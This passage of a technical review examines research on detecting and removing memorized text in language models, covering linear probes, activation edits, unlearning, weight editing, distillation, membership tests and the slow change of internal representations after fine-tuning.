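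Reducing exact copies didn't always reduce near-copies. On Pythia 2.8B, a weak correction cut exact reproduction from 53.5% to 24.8%, but the share of outputs that were close in meaning to the original without matching it exactly rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. Only stronger corrections reduced both.

### An experiment that could decide

These results show that a probe can help control recitation, but not that the probe's own direction produces it. Zhang and colleagues don't report the angle between u and v, or a run that uses u for both jobs. A decisive experiment would keep the model, the probe and the passages fixed and vary only the edit. With Pythia 1B and Slonski's probes, researchers could compare:

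- an exact projection of the probe's direction at every layer and position, with nothing tuned
- the same projection with random directions
- Slonski's tuned push along the probe's direction
- a push of the same kind along random directions, with the probe's score still setting its size and a separate search tuning its strength

Researchers would tune on one set of passages and test on another, recording the loss, whether greedy decoding reproduces the passages, and the accuracy of a newly trained probe.

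If the exact projection raised the loss on memorized passages to the level of unmemorized ones and random projections didn't, the model would depend on the probe's direction to recite. If the projection had little effect and pushing activations along the probe's direction worked no better than pushing them along random ones, the direction would be useful for detecting recitation but play no special part in producing it. If the projection had little effect but pushing along the probe's direction worked better than pushing along random ones, the model would respond to that direction without normally relying on it.

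## Experiments that retrain the model

Editing activations doesn't change a model's weights, so the model recites memorized text again once the edit stops. Retraining changes the weights, and therefore the activations that a probe takes as input. When developers want a model to unlearn a text, they retrain it and usually check whether it still outputs the text. They can also fit a new probe as a second check.

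Rupa and Andy found that after a model stopped reciting memorized texts, probes usually still separated them from controls. Most of these results could reflect differences in wording rather than memorization, though, and the most convincing one comes from a toy network. Fine-tuning can also restore recall that unlearning suppressed.

### One secret at a time

Rupa and Andy trained their toy network on the secret "The launch code for Project Orion is 88492" until it completed the code with a probability of 1.000. They then retrained the one attention head that the network used to recite the code, which changed 0.76% of the network's parameters. The probability of the code fell to 0.0001, while perplexity on other text rose only from 1.39 to 1.40. A new probe on the head's output still separated the secret from control text perfectly.

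They got the same result in two pretrained models:

| Model and text | Recall before | Recall after | Probe accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, launch code | Probability 1.000 | Probability 0.0001 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| Pythia-70M, launch code added by fine-tuning | Log-probability −0.019 | Log-probability −5.72 | 1.000, 1.000 |
| GPT-2 Medium, opening of the Apache licence | Log-probability −0.116 | Log-probability −11.74 | 1.000, 1.000 |

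These probes compare one memorized text with one control, so they can score 1.000 from the wording alone, as the control experiments showed. Rupa and Andy themselves describe the single-secret probe as saturated by construction. In the toy network, a probe also scored 1.000 when neither text contained a code and the openings differed only in the project name.

The probe's accuracy can't show what unlearning did, because it never changed. In a repeat of the experiment with eight different secrets, each in its own network, unlearning worked for four and failed for four, but the probe's accuracy was 1.000 in all eight. It was also 1.000 after each of six unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, which left the secret's probability at 1.000.

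Rupa and Andy set the network's input vectors to zero to show that the probe could fail. Recall disappeared and the probe's accuracy fell from 0.982 to 0.500. But with zeroed inputs, the network processes any two texts of the same length identically, whether or not it has memorized them. When they instead added very strong noise to the input, the probability of the code fell to 0.001, but the probe's accuracy stayed at 0.982.

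A probe trained on other memorized texts avoids this problem, but it failed to detect the launch code in Pythia-70M even before unlearning. Its accuracy stayed at chance, about 0.50, after unlearning, although the log-probability of the code had fallen from about −0.01 to −70.95 per token. The other kind of probe stayed at 1.000, so neither reflected the change in the model's output.

### Fourteen texts in Pythia-70M

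Further tests used texts that Pythia-70M had memorized naturally, and the probe had to classify texts the probe hadn't seen. Recall fell by 0.02 to 62 nats, depending on the unlearning run. The probe's accuracy was 0.929 before unlearning and between 0.857 and 1.000 afterwards. Its accuracy seems to hardly depend on whether the model can still recite the texts.

The three accuracies correspond to 12, 13 and 14 correct answers out of 14, which fits a test with seven memorized texts and seven controls. The lowest accuracy, 0.857, and the highest, 1.000, therefore differ by only two texts. This test is also coarser than the main leave-one-out protocol, which scored 24 versions of each text.

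The starting accuracy of 0.929 is weak evidence of memorization. Rupa and Andy repeatedly shuffled the labels and recorded the best accuracy across several layers each time, to account for choosing the best layer. The 95th percentile of these scores was also 0.929, so about one shuffled labelling in twenty did at least as well as the real one. If the 14 answers had been independent coin flips at each of five independent layers, the 95th percentile would have been only 0.786. The texts are probably similar enough that a probe can often generalize from wrong labels.

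A score of 0.929 after unlearning therefore doesn't show that a memorization signal survived, because the same score before unlearning wasn't clear evidence of one. A score of 1.000 is above the 95th percentile, but word clues or the unlearning itself could produce it. A method that lowers the log-probability of seven texts by dozens of nats treats them differently from the controls, and a new probe might detect the damage they share. That would explain a rise in accuracy after unlearning, which a surviving trace of memorization wouldn't.

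### Weight editing and distillation

Two other experiments used a toy network that had memorized nine strings, each with a project name and a fixed code. The controls were nine other project names whose codes kept changing during training, so the network couldn't memorize them. Both groups had the same kind of opening, which makes this comparison fairer than comparing a licence with a paraphrase.

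The first experiment used MEMIT, a method that edits the weights of feedforward blocks to replace stored facts. In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, the edit lowered the reported probability of the codes from 0.976 to about 0.0001. The probe's accuracy hardly changed at any depth:

| Network | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
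| After editing | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The reported probability is the lowest among the nine codes, so the value of 0.976 before editing means the network had memorized all nine. The value of 0.0001 after editing shows only that the network no longer produced at least one of them. The highest probability would show whether the edit had suppressed all nine. Perplexity also rose from 1.40 to 1.97, so the edit did some general damage.

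The second experiment used distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to copy the output probabilities of another (the teacher). Rupa and Andy trained a teacher that never memorized the nine codes, then used the memorizing network as the student and trained it to match the teacher's outputs. The student stopped producing the codes, but the probe's best accuracy was 0.922 on the student, compared with 0.661 on the teacher.

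Those two figures come from different depths. The teacher's 0.661 is its accuracy at the input, where the probe can use only the project names. The student's 0.922 is from layer 3, where the teacher's accuracy was 0.589. The difference at layer 3 is therefore 0.33, not 0.26.

This is the best evidence in the paper that a trace of memorization can remain after recitation stops. The student and teacher processed the same texts, so clues in the wording should help a probe equally on both. Their output probabilities were also similar, so the student's confidence in its next token is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy. The result hardly changed from the first version of the paper, where the probe's best accuracy on the student was 0.950.

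The trace might still contain very little information. During its original training, the network had to learn which names came with a fixed code and which came with a changing one. A probe can detect that distinction without any information about the digits, so this doesn't show that anyone could recover a code from the student. The result also comes from only 18 openings and a network far smaller than any practical language model.

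### Scores below chance

Rupa and Andy then tried to remove the trace by retraining the model against the probe. Their method, probe-geometry alignment, adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

loss = loss on clean text + λ · sum of (w · (h_memorized − h_control))²

The sum runs over layers and pairs of texts, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The vector w is the probe's direction at each layer, refit as training proceeds. The penalty is zero when the memorized and control texts have the same score along that direction, even if they differ in other directions.

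The first version had the subtitle "Erasing the Cross-Sequence Memorization Signature Below Chance". It reported the results below. The last column shows what the accuracy would be if every answer were reversed:

| Model | Before | After | After, with answers reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, layer 4 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.929 | 0.071 | 0.929 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 1.000 | 0.061 | 0.939 |
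| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 0.452 | 0.548 |

For GPT-2 Medium, the researchers removed two directions from the activations at layer 21 because the basic method had lowered the accuracy only to 0.726.

An accuracy below 0.5 doesn't mean that retraining erased more than an accuracy of 0.5 would. Suppose a probe calls a text memorized if its score is above 0. Before retraining, every memorized text scores +1 and every control −1, so the probe is always right. If retraining swaps these scores, the probe is always wrong, but the two groups are as easy to separate as before, and reversing the probe's answers makes them all correct. In Pythia-70M, reversing the answers gives exactly the accuracy that the probe had at the start.

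A newly trained probe wouldn't make this mistake, because it would learn the new arrangement. Yet in the toy network, new probes also scored below chance when tested on texts they hadn't seen. Leave-one-out testing can produce such scores even when the two groups have become identical. Suppose retraining leaves four pairs with these values along the probe's direction:

| Pair | Memorized text | Control |
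|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |

Both groups contain two 1s and two 3s, so the value can't be used to tell whether a text is memorized. But if we leave out pair 1, the remaining memorized texts average 2.33 and the remaining controls 1.67. A probe with its cutoff at 2 then classifies texts with higher values as memorized and misclassifies both texts in pair 1. The same happens when we leave out any other pair, so the accuracy is 0. Alignment makes this more likely because it shrinks the systematic difference between the groups and leaves small differences in both directions.

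A score far below 0.5 can therefore come from a signal that remains but is reversed, or from a small test on groups that no longer differ. Fitting and testing a new probe on a larger set of texts would help distinguish these cases. The first version includes a test of this kind on Pythia-70M with 24 memorized and 24 clean prompts. After three directions per layer were removed, the original probe's accuracy was 0.07, but a new probe reached about 0.70 in layers 3 to 6, so some of the signal had survived in at least that case.

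A stronger variant refitted the probe after each removal and removed the new direction too. After six removals, no new probe in the relevant layers scored above 0.52, but the log-probability of the Apache licence's opening had fallen by only 0.39 nats. If that is a per-token figure, as elsewhere in the paper, the typical probability of each correct token fell by about a third. An exact 20-token copy would then be about 2,400 times less likely in a random sample, though greedy decoding might still produce it. The probe was at chance while the model kept much of its ability to predict the text, the reverse of the result after unlearning.

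The first version proposed counting unlearning as successful only if the model no longer produced the text and the probe's accuracy was at most 0.5. A perfectly reversed probe would meet the accuracy condition. The current version includes the shuffled-label threshold of 0.929 and an appendix on reversed probes, which make the scores easier to interpret. Projecting out the probe's direction took the gap at the edited layer from +0.44 to −0.19 in the first version, but in the current version the gap shrinks and stays positive.

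### Information in the activations and at the readout

Retraining could leave the information in the activations unchanged and alter only how the readout turns it into token probabilities. Dai and colleagues measure the two separately. At each layer, they train a linear probe to predict the next token of the true text, so it has one class per token and not just two classes for members and non-members. They compare its loss with that of a baseline that knows only how common each token is:

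D = mean of (baseline loss − probe loss)

They call D the decodable information. For the second measure, they apply the model's own readout directly to the same layer's activations. This gives the used information:

U = mean of (baseline loss − loss through the model's readout)

The gap between the two is

G = D − U = mean of (loss through the model's readout − probe loss)

Suppose the baseline gives the true token a probability of 0.01, the probe gives it 0.20 and the model's readout gives it 0.05. The losses are 4.61, 1.61 and 3.00 nats, so D is 3.00, U is 1.61 and G is 1.39. The layer contains information about the next token that the model's readout can't yet use.

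The name "used" overstates what U measures in the middle layers, because the information there may be in a form that later layers have yet to convert. D gives only a lower bound on the information present, because a linear probe can miss some of it. Dai and colleagues therefore focus on how D and U change with training.

They compare these changes for members, which were in the retraining data, and non-members, which weren't. The difference-in-differences subtracts whatever happened to both groups:

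DiD = average change for members − average change for non-members

If U falls by 0.10 nats for members and by 0.30 for non-members, the result is −0.10 − (−0.30) = +0.20. The result can therefore be positive even when training makes U worse for both groups, as long as U falls less for members.

#### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Dai and colleagues fine-tuned Tulu 2 7B on competition maths problems. Both D and U rose more for members than for non-members, and this difference grew with more passes over the data. Ordinary fine-tuning thus changed both what a probe could decode and what the readout could use.

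They also tested the Active Data Reconstruction Attack, a reinforcement-learning method for detecting membership. It retrains the model with rewards for reconstructing a text, on the assumption that the model will more easily reconstruct texts it has seen before. This training reduced U overall, by as much as 0.83 nats in later layers, but less for members. In one variant, the difference-in-differences for U reached +0.18 nats on one set of problems and +0.20 on another, while D showed no comparable difference. The result held when they compared the model with the fine-tuned version it had been before reinforcement learning.

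Output measures would have detected this change because the loss on members and non-members diverged, but a test using only information decodable from the activations would have largely missed it. The samples were small, with 32 problems per run in one set and 64 in the other.

#### Swapping activations between two models

Dai and colleagues used activation patching to find where in the model this difference arises. They ran the original and retrained models on the same text and swapped their residual streams at one layer. For each swap, they calculated what share of the full member effect on the loss was present:

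R_forward = effect in the original model with the retrained model's activations / full effect

R_reverse = effect in the retrained model with the original model's activations / full effect

Suppose the full effect is 0.20 nats. If copying the retrained model's activations into the original model produces an effect of 0.15 nats, R_forward is 0.75. If the reverse swap leaves an effect of 0.05 nats, R_reverse is 0.25. The difference of +0.50 means most of the effect is already in the activations at that layer. A negative difference would mean the effect mostly depends on the weights of later layers.

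At layer 8, the difference was negative for both sets of problems, with 95% intervals of −1.41 to −0.48 and −1.20 to −0.63. At layer 20, it was positive for the larger set, with an interval of 0.31 to 0.93, so the effect in that set arises between layers 8 and 20. For the smaller set, the interval at layer 20 was −3.04 to 0.59, which is too wide to support a conclusion, because dividing by a full effect close to zero made the ratio unstable.

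These results complicate the idea that reinforcement learning changes only the readout. The effect was already in the activations by layer 20, before the final normalization and unembedding matrix, so "readout" here has to include the middle layers that prepare information for the output. Dai and colleagues also found a small member-specific rise in D of 0.022 nats at layer 8 for one set of problems, so a little of the effect may come from what the activations contain.

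### Training that rewards only the answer

Training can also make a model behave differently on members than on non-members without a matching change in likelihood. Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer. They included 64 problems from the MATH-500 benchmark in the 640 training prompts and held out another 64. The model never saw the published solutions. It wrote 32 attempts at each problem and was rewarded mainly for correct answers, with a small bonus for the right format.

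| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on members | 0.141 | 0.170 |
| Accuracy on non-members | 0.132 | 0.088 |
| Gap in accuracy | 0.009 | 0.082 |
| AUROC of loss on the published solutions | 0.491 | 0.494 |

The accuracy gap grew ninefold, but the loss still didn't separate members from non-members. Fine-tuning the same model directly on the solutions raised the AUROC to 0.661 after one pass and 0.908 after two.

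By the end of training, the reward had raised the loss on the published solutions by 0.56 nats per token for members and by almost exactly the same amount for non-members, so the increase didn't distinguish the two groups. The model had come to assign lower probability to the wording of published solutions in general, while getting slightly better at the problems it practised.

More of the new gap came from the fall in accuracy on non-members (0.044) than from the rise on members (0.029). The 95% interval, 0.008 to 0.159, is centred near 0.08, so it seems to describe the final gap and not the increase from 0.009. The evidence that training widened the gap is therefore weaker than a comparison of the gaps before and after training suggests.

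The internal measures also missed the difference. In the deep layers, the difference-in-differences was only +0.002 nats for D and +0.028 for U, compared with +0.042 and +0.182 after fine-tuning on the solutions. But D and U also concern the wording of the published solution, which was not used in the training. Dai and colleagues report no membership probe for this model, so one might have detected which problems the model had practised.

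This case involves solving problems rather than reciting text. As with the canaries, two measures of the output disagreed after retraining, so a probe that predicted one would fail to predict the other.

### Output that changes before the activations

Disagreement between the output and the activations can also depend on how long the retraining lasts. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, tracked both over millions of training steps. They trained small, 12.6-million-parameter transformers on an artificial grammar with a four-level hierarchy of symbols. Each symbol can be written in several equivalent ways, much as a phrase has synonyms.

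In the main experiment, each symbol had six equivalent forms. Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on text that used only three of them. The training did not explicitly penalize the other three. At first, about half of the rules in the model's output were absent from the new text. That share soon fell close to zero at every level.

The activations took orders of magnitude longer to change than the outputs. Luo and colleagues replaced one form with a deleted synonym and measured how similar the activations stayed. The similarity remained near 1 long after the model had stopped producing the deleted forms. At each checkpoint, they also fitted a linear probe to identify symbols written in the kept forms, then tested it on symbols written in the deleted forms. The probe worked well on these too, so the activations represented both kinds of synonym in the same way.

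The model also still used this information. When deleted forms appeared in the prompt, the model interpreted them correctly and continued the text with kept forms. Its loss on such text stayed close to the best possible value until the activations changed. A model might similarly stop writing a memorized passage but still recognize it in a prompt, although Luo and colleagues didn't test memorized passages.

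#### Why the two changes take different times

Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to a consistent push from the training data and the slow one to noise. With their training method, each step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η. If the steps all point the same way, the weight moves a distance of about η · t after t steps. If their directions vary at random, the steps partly cancel and the distance is about η · √t. The time needed to move a distance d is then

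t = d / η for a consistent push

t = d² / η² for random noise

Tripling the learning rate should therefore make the first change three times as fast and the second nine times as fast. At three learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.0003, the share of deleted forms followed the first formula, and the probe's accuracy followed the second.

In another test, they changed the loss so that it stopped lowering the probability of tokens that were already very unlikely. The model's use of deleted forms levelled off at a small value, but the activations changed on the same schedule as before, so something other than continued suppression of the output eventually erased the information. When they added a strong pull towards the original weights, the output still changed quickly, but the probe stayed accurate for the whole run.

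During the fast change, forms at the lowest level disappeared first. The time forms at level ℓ took to disappear was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of forms kept. With three forms kept, the top level should take about 3² / 3^0.5 = 5.2 times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues derive this relationship from how much the new data change the probability of the next token, which is less at higher levels. The derivation strictly holds only for the lowest level, and they leave open why the relationship also fits the others.

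#### From a grammar to ordinary language

Luo and colleagues found the same order in a 34-million-parameter model that they trained on mixed English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone for 100,000 steps. The model almost stopped writing French well before step 100, but its representations of French began to deteriorate only after about step 100. The researchers measured the deterioration by comparing the model's activations for normal sentences with those for the same sentences in scrambled order. The two became more alike as the model lost its ability to represent French.

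English and Turkish gave a similar result, so the result doesn't depend on the two languages being closely related. Two code models (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) fine-tuned to prefer one formatting style showed the separation only in some cases.

The timing may differ for memorized text. A language affects almost every prediction the model makes, whereas a memorized passage may depend on a few distinctive associations. Unlearning methods also train the model directly against producing the passage, while this fine-tuning only left some forms out. If the same pattern holds, a probe fitted soon after unlearning should find a trace of the passage even when the output has changed completely, and the result could depend on the learning rate and the number of steps as much as on the unlearning method.
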